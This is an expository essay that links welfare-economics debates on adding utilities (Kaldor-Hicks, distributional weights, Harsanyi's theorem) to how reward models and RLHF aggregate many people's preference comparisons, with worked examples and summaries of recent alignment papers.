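Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the problem to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that all work on different principles. An economist could ignore the thermometers and decide personally what is good for society, but Hicks thought that was a job for prophets and social reformers. The economist could also take a weighted sum of the readings, but Hicks saw no reason to prefer any one set of weights, even equal weights.

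### Adding euros

Economists usually add money instead. If Anna would pay €10 for the new timetable and Ben would need €8 to make up for it, the total is +€2. The standard defence is the compensation test that Nicholas Kaldor and Hicks proposed in 1939. Anna could pay Ben €8 and still be €2 ahead, so the change could leave her better off and him no worse off. The test doesn't require comparing Anna's utility with Ben's.

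Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which helped bread buyers but hurt landowners. According to Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Kaldor thought that an economist only had to show that the landowners could be fully compensated, and that whether they should be was "a political question".

If Anna really pays Ben, the argument is strong. If she doesn't, Ben is simply €8 worse off. Suppose he is poorer than Anna, and a euro is worth twice as much to him. If we count a euro as worth 1 to Anna, the change in total utility is

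10 × 1 − 8 × 2 = −6

even though the money total is +2.

This objection is almost as old as consumer surplus. *Consumer surplus* (Ekelund and Hébert, 1985) traces it to Louis Bordas, an engineer who in 1847 criticised Dupuit's method of valuing bridges. Bordas objected that the cost to taxpayers and the benefit to the people who crossed a bridge were "altogether of a different kind", although both were in money. Dupuit had tried to avoid the issue by leaving the distribution of income to the state.

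Adding euros with equal weights is right if an extra euro has the same social value whether Anna or Ben receives it. McFadden describes an ideal in which this is true because the government has already made all the feasible and desirable transfers between people. But anyone who relies on this argument has to believe that the government has actually made those transfers.

The money total can also give contradictory results when a change affects prices throughout an economy. Suppose Anna and Ben live on an island that produces 100 loaves and 100 fish a week. Anna has €150 a week and always spends 80 percent of it on bread and the rest on fish. Ben has €50 and always spends 80 percent of it on fish and the rest on bread. Together they spend €130 on bread and €70 on fish, so a loaf costs €1.30 and a fish costs €0.70.

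A reform then swaps their incomes, and the prices swap too. At the new prices, Ben could give up €77.50 and be as well off as he was before the reform, while Anna would need €53.50 to be as well off as she was, so the reform seems to be worth €24. But a second reform that swapped the incomes back would also seem to be worth €24, with Anna gaining instead of Ben.

Neither reform produces more food. If Ben handed over the €53.50, Anna would spend most of it on bread, the price of bread would rise, and the money would no longer fully compensate her. Feldman credits Boadway with discovering this problem in 1974, and reports later work showing that it usually arises in moves between efficient situations when relative prices change. Scitovsky had already shown in 1941 that the compensation test itself can approve both a reform and its repeal.

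The ordinary logsum measure avoids the contradiction because it assumes no income effects. Each person's compensating variations for a change and for its reversal are then equal and opposite. The money total is therefore consistent, but a euro may still be worth different amounts to Anna and Ben.

### Weighting the euros

The usual reply to the objection about Ben is to give his euros more weight. With distributional weights of 1 for Anna and 2 for Ben, the total is −6, so the timetable fails.

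The weights are hard to choose. If utility depends on the logarithm of income, the value of a euro is inversely proportional to income, so Ben's weight is 2 if he earns half as much as Anna. If the value of a euro is instead inversely proportional to the square of income, his weight is 4 and the total is −22. In this example, we only need to know whether a euro is worth more than 1.25 times as much to Ben as to Anna, because the total changes sign at that ratio.

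Ben's choices among gambles could show how quickly a euro would lose value to him as he got richer. To turn this into a weight, we would also have to assume that Anna and Ben get the same utility from the same income, which no choice by either of them can confirm.

British guidance gives weights a role but still lets analysts treat some gains and losses as if a pound were worth the same to everyone. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) tells officials that taxes, grants and other transfers don't in themselves make society better or worse off. Officials can enter a transfer as both a cost and a benefit, so that it cancels out, or leave it out of the main calculation. But if Anna's weight is 1 and Ben's is 2, moving £1 from Anna to Ben would be a gain of 1. HM Treasury does require a separate distributional analysis showing who gains and who loses from transfers. Civil Service World's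 *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes the new edition's stronger encouragement to use distributional weights where relevant.

The details of how to apply distributional weights to transport are still being worked out. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (May 2026) reviews the department's method and considers how benefits pass between markets. If a better train raises rents near its stations, for example, some of the tenants' benefit goes to their landlords, so an analyst who applied the tenants' weight to the whole benefit would get the wrong total.

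### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published an argument for adding utilities that doesn't involve money. It assumes that the population is fixed and that we can rank gambles as well as certain outcomes (Greaves, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*).

1. For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives that person a utility scale.
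2. The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

overall value = a₁ × u₁ + a₂ × u₂ + …

where every weight, a, is positive.

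A coin toss shows why the formula has to be a sum. Suppose heads gives Anna a utility of 1 and Ben 0, and tails gives the reverse. Each has an expected utility of 0.5. An outcome that gives both 0.5 for certain is as good for each person as the coin toss, so by the third assumption it is as good overall. By the second assumption, the overall value of the coin toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes. The equal outcome must therefore be worth the average of the two unequal ones, with no bonus for equality.

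Someone who cares about equality might reject the third assumption because one person ends up with nothing however the coin lands. Greaves also mentions the objection that people can be wrong about the odds, and that their beliefs don't deserve the same deference as their tastes.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism even if we accept its assumptions. Utilitarians want to maximise total well-being, and utility on von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale might not measure that. Suppose Anna and Ben are both indifferent between a well-being of 25 for certain and a coin toss between 0 and 100. A utility equal to the square root of well-being fits this, because 25 gives a utility of 5 and the coin toss gives 0 or 10, which averages 5. Their utilities add up to 10 if both have a well-being of 25, and to 8 if one has 64 and the other has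 0. Harsanyi's formula with equal weights therefore ranks the first outcome higher, while a utilitarian who adds up well-being prefers the second, because total well-being is 64 rather than 50.

Harsanyi replied that anyone who accepts the formula is a utilitarian in practice, and that refusing to call these utilities welfare is a "camouflage operation". Greaves defends him better by arguing that there may have been no separate, precise scale of well-being for him to get wrong. Before decision theory, words such as "happiness" may not have been precise enough to determine whether a level of well-being labelled 25 was a quarter or half of the way from the level labelled 0 to the level labelled 100. On this view, Harsanyi chose one reasonable way to make such words precise, and the disagreement is mostly about language. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) add assumptions to the theorem so that its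 conclusion has a utilitarian interpretation.

The three assumptions don't determine the weights. If we double Ben's utilities and halve his weight, the overall ranking stays the same. In the timetable example, if Anna and Ben are both neutral about small risks, weights of 1 and 1 on their euros satisfy all three assumptions, and so do weights of 1 and 2. Greaves accepts this objection. Other economists have made the weights equal by adding an axiom of anonymity, under which it doesn't matter which person has which level of utility. But this axiom makes sense only if Anna's and Ben's levels are already in the same unit.

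### The unit hidden in a Bradley–Terry utility

AI researchers now cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding people's utilities. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) use it to justify trying to learn the population's average utility. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) fit a separate Bradley–Terry utility to each person's choices and then take a weighted sum.

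Harsanyi's theorem applies to utilities that represent choices among gambles. A Bradley–Terry utility gets its unit from the noise in someone's choices between options that are not gambles, so using it in Harsanyi's formula also requires assuming that it differs from a gamble-based utility only in its unit and zero point. Even under that assumption, the theorem does not determine how much weight each person should get, and simply adding Bradley–Terry utilities implicitly sets those weights according to how noisy each person's choices are.

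Suppose we did have a common unit, and that in this unit person i gets d_i more utility from answer A than from answer B. The noise in that person's choices has size σ_i. They choose A with probability

P_i(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d_i / σ_i))

The Bradley–Terry model sets the size of the noise to 1 for everyone, so the gap it estimates for this person is g_i = d_i / σ_i. Adding the estimated gaps gives

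Σ_i g_i = Σ_i (1 / σ_i) × d_i

The equal weights on the left are unequal weights on the right. Someone with half as much noise counts twice as much.

Suppose that, in a common unit, Anna prefers a cautious answer by 1 and Ben prefers a short answer by 2. The noise in their choices has size 0.5 for Anna and 2 for Ben. Anna chooses the cautious answer 88 percent of the time, so her estimated gap under the Bradley–Terry model is 2. Ben chooses the short answer 73 percent of the time, so his estimated gap is 1. Adding the estimates puts the cautious answer ahead by 1, but in the common unit the short answer is ahead by 1.

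Converting utility into money creates a similar problem. If μ_i is the value of a euro to person i, a utility change of d_i is worth d_i / μ_i euros. Ben's loss from the timetable was 16 in utility, but it counted as only €8 because a euro was worth 2 to him. Every yardstick has its own built-in weights:

| What we add up | One person's contribution | Who counts for more |
|---|---|---|
| Euros | d_i / (value of a euro to them) | People for whom money matters less |
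| Minutes | d_i / (value of a minute to them) | People for whom time matters less |
| Bradley–Terry utilities | d_i / (size of their noise) | People who choose more consistently |

Adding a price to the data wouldn't solve this. McFadden's model measures the noise in euros and lets its size differ between people. If we knew the size of each person's noise, we could multiply their Bradley–Terry gap by it and get a money value, since (d_i / σ_i) × (σ_i / μ_i) = d_i / μ_i. But adding these values would give more weight to people who care less about money (those with a smaller μ_i), instead of people who choose more consistently, and we still wouldn't know d_i.

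Aouad and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that everyone's noise has the same size in a common unit. If so, the average of the Bradley–Terry utilities is the average utility. But we can't test this assumption from the choices, because they reveal only the ratio d_i / σ_i.

The difference could matter in practice. Wojtowicz and colleagues study choices about which patient should get a kidney and which organisation should get donated food. In both, people mostly agree about which features should count in favour of a recipient, and differ more in how strongly. Suppose two respondents both favour the patient who would gain more years of life, but one respondent's coefficient on years of life is twice as large. That person might care twice as much about years of life, or might apply the same values more carefully.

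Asking the same question again doesn't separate these explanations. In the kidney data, 23 percent of the comparisons repeated a question the person had already seen, and their answer changed in 6.9 percent of these repeats. Someone who often changes their answer may have noisy judgement, or may not mind much which patient is chosen. The repeats help us estimate d_i / σ_i but not d_i itself.

Following a simple rule can also give someone a lot of influence over the total. If one person chooses the shorter answer 98 percent of the time, their estimated gap is 3.9. Someone who weighs each case and chooses the longer answer 60 percent of the time has a gap of 0.4. The first person outweighs nine people like the second, although following a rule consistently doesn't show that the outcome matters more to the person who follows it.

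### Could either weighting be fair?

There is a respectable argument for using noise as a common unit. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparisons between people with an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the just perceivable increment of happiness. If the smallest improvement Anna can notice counts as much as the smallest Ben can notice, we have a common unit.

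Bradley–Terry utilities can look like a version of this. Suppose we call a difference noticeable when a person chooses the better option 75 percent of the time. A noticeable difference is then a Bradley–Terry gap of 1.1 for everyone, so adding the utilities counts everyone's noticeable differences equally.

But Edgeworth's increments measure happiness, and the noise in someone's choices between answers can come from more than the limits of what they can feel. They may be tired, or have reasons that the model leaves out. Even if the noise reflected only sensitivity, it isn't obvious that a person who can detect finer differences should therefore have more influence.

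Giving more weight to consistent people makes more sense when everyone is trying to judge the same fact, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with a particular tablet. If consistent labelers are also more accurate, their labels are better evidence. But when Anna and Ben want different things, Ben's inconsistency is no reason to think he has less at stake.

The case for adding euros is strongest when the winners actually compensate the losers. Weighting by noise has no direct equivalent to this compensation, because Anna can give Ben €8 but can't give him her consistency. However, weighting by noise doesn't automatically favour the rich. Which weighting is less objectionable may depend on the decision, and there may be a good argument for either that nobody has made yet.

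Some safeguards don't need a common unit. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider requiring that nobody be worse off than if the AI system chose between the options at random. Doubling Ben's utilities doesn't change whether he is worse off. The same is true of a rule that nobody may lose more than 5 percent of the most they could have gained. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider maximising the welfare of the worst-off person, but that requires a common unit, because we have to know who is worst off.

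One study tested minimum welfare levels on the choices of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. Without a minimum, maximising the sum of utilities left some people worse off than random choice would have. With a minimum, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare was lower. The size of that drop depends on how the average weights each person, so it can't measure how much well-being is lost by setting a minimum.

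## What does a reward model fitted to many people add up?

Suppose we could measure everyone's utility in a common unit, and the noise in people's choices were the same size for everyone in that unit. Adding up Bradley–Terry utilities fitted to each person would then give the right total. But developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model, as if a single person had made them all. The pooled rewards generally aren't the average of people's utilities, and they can favour an answer that leaves people worse off on average.

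### A majority with little at stake

Aouad and colleagues show this with a population of two groups. Imagine that a developer is deciding whether a language model should put jokes in its answers. Jokes raise the utility of 70 percent of users by 1 and lower the utility of the other 30 percent by 3. The average change is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

so jokes make people worse off on average. Now the developer asks randomly chosen users to compare an answer with jokes to one without. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people in the majority choose the jokes 73 percent of the time, and people in the minority choose them 5 percent of the time. The overall share is

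0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526

A pooled reward model turns this 52.6 percent into a reward gap of 0.10 in favour of jokes.

The mistake remains however much the minority suffers. If jokes lowered their utility by 100 instead of 3, the average change would be −29.3, but jokes would still win 51.2 percent of the comparisons. At a loss of 3, the minority already rejected jokes 95 percent of the time, so a stronger objection could barely change their choices.

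Aouad and colleagues also derive a general result for the case where utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and the differences between the answers people compare are normally distributed. The pooled reward is then proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so people with strong preferences get less weight. When someone chooses an option with probability P, the variance of that choice is P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for a 99 percent preference.

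Suppose only one feature matters, and the answers in a typical comparison differ by about one unit of it. Someone who cares about the feature with strength 1 gets a weight of 0.207, and someone who cares with strength 3 gets 0.115. Each person's influence on the pooled reward is their weight times their strength, which is 0.207 for the first person and 0.344 for the second. The second person cares three times as much but has only 1.7 times the influence.

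Aouad and colleagues seem to go too far in saying that people with extremely strong preferences are ignored in the limit. The weight on a very strong preference falls in inverse proportion to its strength, so its influence levels off at about 0.4 instead of disappearing. People with such preferences each get something like one vote, however much they stand to lose.

Pooling equally limits the influence of people who choose consistently. This can be an advantage when they are consistent only because they follow a simple rule, but not when they are consistent because the outcome matters a lot to them.

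### A voting rule from the eighteenth century

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that reward models fitted to many people's pooled preferences in effect rank answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by the share of comparisons it would win against a randomly chosen alternative.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. It assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. In the best-fitting model, the predicted share of wins for each answer y must equal its actual share:

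share of comparisons y wins = average over opponents z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The right-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The equation goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, and other researchers had published the link to Borda's rule by 2009.

A Borda score depends on which other answers are in the comparisons. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a short answer to a cautious one, and the rest prefer the cautious one. The developer then adds a copy of the cautious answer with a typo in it. Everyone prefers the clean copy, but the typo doesn't change anyone's choice between caution and brevity. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that people always choose what they prefer:

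| Answer | Against short | Against cautious | Against cautious with typo | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Cautious with typo | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If all three pairs are equally common, the cautious answer now gets the highest reward, even though nobody's utility for it or for the short answer has changed. The fitted model scores the cautious answer 0.3 above the short one and predicts that 58 percent of people will choose it, but only 40 percent do.

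Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen in real data. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to answers that have many near-copies. The developer then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

Some developers also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. This changes the voting rule, and the winner is now the answer that beats the most others. The short answer would win under this rule, since it beats two others and the cautious answer beats only one.

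Borda's rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. *Distributional Preference Learning* explains why strong preferences count for less under this rule. Calculating a Borda score is in effect like averaging people's utilities for an answer, except that we first replace each utility with its percentile among all the answers. If utilities follow a bell curve, an answer two standard deviations above the average is at the 98th percentile, so one four standard deviations above it can gain only another two points. The paper's example is information about Pell Grants, which the US government gives to students from low-income families. The minority of students who need this information care about it a lot, but pooling everyone's preferences gives theirs too little weight.

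A real reward model has to score every answer with the same network, so it only approximates Borda's rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and others proved that a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first. The weights that best fit all the other comparisons may get that one wrong.

### Can a better method recover the average?

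No method can recover average utility from pooled comparisons without further assumptions. If jokes raised everyone's utility by 0.10 in a second population, they would also win 52.6 percent of comparisons, so the data would look the same as in the population with a 30 percent minority. But the average change in utility would be +0.10 in the second population, compared with −0.2 in the one with the minority.

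Aouad and colleagues propose assuming that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The majority's choice would then also be the choice with the higher average utility. Under this assumption, for every person who likes jokes more than average, another likes them less than average by the same amount. If the average person is indifferent between two answers, these differences cancel and each answer wins half the comparisons. If the average person prefers one answer, it wins more than half.

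Their method, the sign estimator, uses this fact. An ordinary reward model is trained to predict how often people choose each answer. The sign estimator instead finds rewards that score the chosen answer higher in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the margin. This only requires changing the training penalty. Because the exact number of misranked comparisons is hard to minimise, Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation to it.

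The ordinary method can go wrong even when the symmetry assumption holds. In an example from the paper, half the population has weights of 2 and −1 on two features, say warmth and length, and the other half has weights of 0 and 1. The average weights are therefore 1 for warmth and 0 for length. But pooling discounts the first half's preferences because they are stronger overall, so the pooled reward model gives length a positive weight, about a quarter of the weight it gives warmth. The sign estimator gets the average right, given enough data.

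The sign estimator doesn't solve the problem with the jokes. It would also rank them higher, because they win 52.6 percent of comparisons. The majority's utility is 1.2 above the average and the minority's is 2.8 below it, so the distribution isn't symmetric. Economic models of varied tastes often assume symmetry, but that assumption rules out cases where a small group has an unusually large amount at stake.

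Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people. Each was a "digital twin", based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin would be to prefer one answer to another, using 43,834 pairs. From these probabilities the researchers fitted a utility function for each twin, and they treated the average of the 200 functions as the truth. They then generated individual choices and tried to recover that average:

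| Measure | Ordinary pooling | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between estimated and true average weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 11.6% | 8.2% |

An angle of 0° would be a perfect match and 90° would mean no relationship, so even the better estimate is far from the true weights. It still ranks most pairs correctly, probably because the answers in the data differ mainly in ways on which the estimated and true weights agree. When the researchers made the differences between twins about 3.5 times as large (a twelvefold increase in the variance of their utilities), the disagreement rose to 18.2 percent for ordinary pooling and 11.2 percent for the sign estimator. Sorting the twins into two groups and fitting a reward model to each worked better than ordinary pooling but not as well as the sign estimator.

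The researchers didn't force the twins' utilities to be symmetric, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry. But "average utility" here is an average of Bradley–Terry utilities, and it measures average welfare only if everyone's choices are equally noisy, which is true by construction in a simulation.

### Asking the same person twice

More information about each person could replace the symmetry assumption. Suppose the developer asks every user to compare jokes with no jokes twice, with fresh noise each time. In the population with the unhappy minority, 37 percent of people choose jokes both times. In the population where everyone gains 0.10, 28 percent do. This difference distinguishes the two populations, even though jokes win the same share of comparisons in both.

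Halpern and colleagues report similar results for more realistic settings. With one comparison from each person, a developer can't distinguish a population in which nobody cares from one split evenly between two strongly opposed camps. Two comparisons from each person are enough to identify how preferences vary across the population, provided the preferences have a suitable structure, and asking people to pick the best of three answers can also be enough. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, also argue for using preferences over three answers when labelers differ.

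These methods would let a developer calculate the average or any other combination of people's utilities. A developer who cares about fairness could favour an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 over one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, although both have the same average. Each person's utilities would still be measured in units of that person's own noise, so treating those units as equal across people would remain an assumption.

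### How much can pooling lose?

If a developer has only pooled comparisons, the next best thing to recovering the average is a limit on the damage. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define the distortion of a training method as the largest possible value of

highest achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry formula with the same precision, k:

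P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (u(A) − u(B))))

If people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99 percent of cases, k is about 4.6.

They prove that when each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is 2.34 when k is 4.6. To see why, suppose there are many possible answers, and one of them is special. It is worth 1 to 19 percent of people, who get nothing from the other answers. The remaining 81 percent get 0.1 from every other answer and nothing from the special one. In a comparison with any other answer, the minority chooses the special one 99 percent of the time and the majority chooses it 39 percent of the time. Overall, it wins half its comparisons. All the others also win half of theirs, so the data contain no clue about which answer is special. Its average utility is 0.19, against 0.08 for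 each of the others, and a method that has to guess will usually miss it.

The cause is the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. When two options differ only slightly in utility, choice probabilities change by 1.15 per unit of difference, but a difference of a full unit changes them by only 0.49. A small preference can therefore count for up to 2.34 times as much per unit as a large one, which equals the limit in the theorem.

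Standard training doesn't achieve this limit. Gölz and colleagues compare it with Nash learning from human feedback, a method that doesn't use rewards. It treats training as a game between two players, who each choose a mix of answers. A random person compares one answer from each mix, and the player whose answer they prefer wins. The method looks for a mix that no other mix can beat more than half the time. In the example with the typo, it would always give the short answer, because that answer beats both others.

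When there is no limit on how far the trained model may drift from the starting model, the guarantees are as follows:

| Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning (the best possible guarantee) | RLHF, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because their choices then reveal less about the strength of their preferences.

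The true distortion of RLHF lies between the two columns. For large k it is at least about k, which is twice the best possible figure. With a limit on drift, it can grow exponentially with k. The guarantee for Nash learning stays the same under that limit, when compared with the best model that drifts no further.

RLHF can fail when there is such a limit. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are against an expert's answers, which the language model can almost never produce. The model can choose between a plain answer and a specialised one. For 96 percent of people, the expert's answer is worth 1, the plain answer 0.2 and the specialised answer 0. The other 4 percent get 1 from the specialised answer and 0 from the other two. With k at 4.6, the plain answer beats the expert's 4.4 percent of the time and the specialised answer beats it 4.9 percent of the time. The specialised answer therefore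 gets the higher reward, and RLHF steers the model towards it, even though its average utility is 0.04 and the plain answer's is 0.19.

This example only works if the compared answers are very different from what the model can write. Gölz and colleagues don't know how large the distortion of RLHF can be when the answers come from the starting model, as is common. A distortion bound also describes the worst possible population, and the distortion in a real one may be much smaller. The same results apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to many users' votes, so the top-ranked model doesn't necessarily have the highest average utility.

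Even the optimal method makes the wrong choice about jokes, because it follows the majority when there are only two options. If we rescale the example so that the minority gains 1 from an answer without jokes and the majority gains a third from an answer with them, the average gain is 0.30 without jokes and 0.23 with them. The ratio is 1.29, within the guarantee of 1.66 for this level of precision.

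That ratio depends on where zero is. If both answers gave everyone an extra 1 unit, people would make the same choices and the loss would be the same size, but the ratio would fall to 1.05. Average utility requires a unit of utility to mean the same for everyone, and distortion therefore also requires zero to represent an outcome with no value. Comparisons between answers can't establish either assumption.

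### Different answers for different groups

A language model doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. If it were told which users disliked jokes, it could include jokes only for the others, which would raise average utility by 0.7. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies a less ambitious version, in which the model is told some of the groups each user belongs to, such as an age group or a profession.

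Overlapping groups make this difficult. A developer could train one model for older people and another for doctors, but an older doctor can get only one answer. Training a model for every combination of groups would leave too little data for each. The researchers' method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), keeps one mix of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted combination of their groups' mixes. It adjusts both the mixes and the weights after every comparison.

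Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this achieves the optimal distortion limit for every group at once. Each group's benchmark is the best single mix of answers for that group. The guarantee improves when members of a group agree, and the distortion approaches 1 if they all share a favourite answer and the drift limit allows the model to give it.

They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and on synthetic ratings of six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. For the second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied the ratings while playing sixteen different personas. The learning methods saw only one simulated comparison per person, in which the option with the higher rating won. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-off group:

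| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

GLHF did best in both tests, but on the coffee data it was only slightly better than serving a random coffee. Nash learning did worse than random choice on that data because it improved the average for the population at the expense of some groups. Random choice did much worse in the second test, where two of the six answers were factually wrong. GLHF still did better than Nash learning when the researchers added Bradley–Terry noise to the comparisons.

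These tests define welfare as the average rescaled rating, which assumes that a coffee one person rates 4 and another rates 2 is as good for the two of them together as a coffee both rate 3. This assumption is easier to inspect than one about the size of the noise, but people may use rating scales differently. The method can help only when it is possible to treat people differently. It can't help two groups who disagree about which patient should get a kidney, because only one patient can have it.

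### From a model's behaviour to each person's welfare

A decision of that kind calls for a way to see who gains and who loses. Wojtowicz and colleagues provide one for cases where each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. They summarise everything a model does in an impact vector, which records how much of each feature the model delivers compared with choosing at random:

impact = average over decisions of (difference in features between the two options) × (probability of choosing the first − ½)

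Suppose a model faces one kind of decision, in which the first answer has 2 more units of caution than the second and 1 less unit of brevity. If the model chooses the first answer 80 percent of the time, that is 30 percentage points more often than a coin toss would, so its impact is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 on caution and 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3 on brevity. A person's welfare is the sum of these impacts, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature. If Anna gives caution a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.5, her welfare is 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45. If Ben gives them weights of 0.2 and 1, his is 0.12 − 0.3 = −0.18, so he would be better off if the model tossed a coin.

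Because welfare is a weighted sum of the impact, the best model for the average person is easy to find. The developer averages everyone's weights and always chooses the option that scores higher under that average. A minimum that nobody may fall below is also easy to add, and it has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a pooled reward model, used directly to make choices, has the same impact as picking a random labeler for each decision and doing what that labeler would choose. In the joke example, the reward model would include jokes 52.6 percent of the time. Compared with a coin toss, this lowers average utility by only 0.005, but the loss grows to 0.1 if RLHF then pushes the model to choose the higher-reward option nearly every time.

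If labelers always choose what they prefer and all label equally often, the pooled model amounts to a random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen person decides each case. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much average welfare this would lose in four sets of human choices, compared with the best possible model:

| Choices about | Loss of average welfare |
|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 15.7% |
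| Which answer from a language model is better | 26.0% |
| Which organisation gets donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% |

The loss was smaller where people agreed more. In theory, a random dictatorship could lose almost all of the achievable welfare, because a small group could have an enormous stake in a question that everyone else cares about only slightly.

An important advantage of a random dictatorship is that nobody can gain by lying, because a labeler whose turn it is to decide does best by choosing what they really prefer. If a method counted strength of preference, people who mildly liked jokes could claim to love them, and the developer would need a way to check.

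The percentages in the table depend on two assumptions about utility. The first is that utility is a weighted sum of the chosen features. Wojtowicz and colleagues checked this by adding squared features, and found that ignoring them would reduce welfare by at most 4 percent. The second is that the Bradley–Terry utilities they fitted to each person's choices have the same unit for everyone, which can't be confirmed from the choices.
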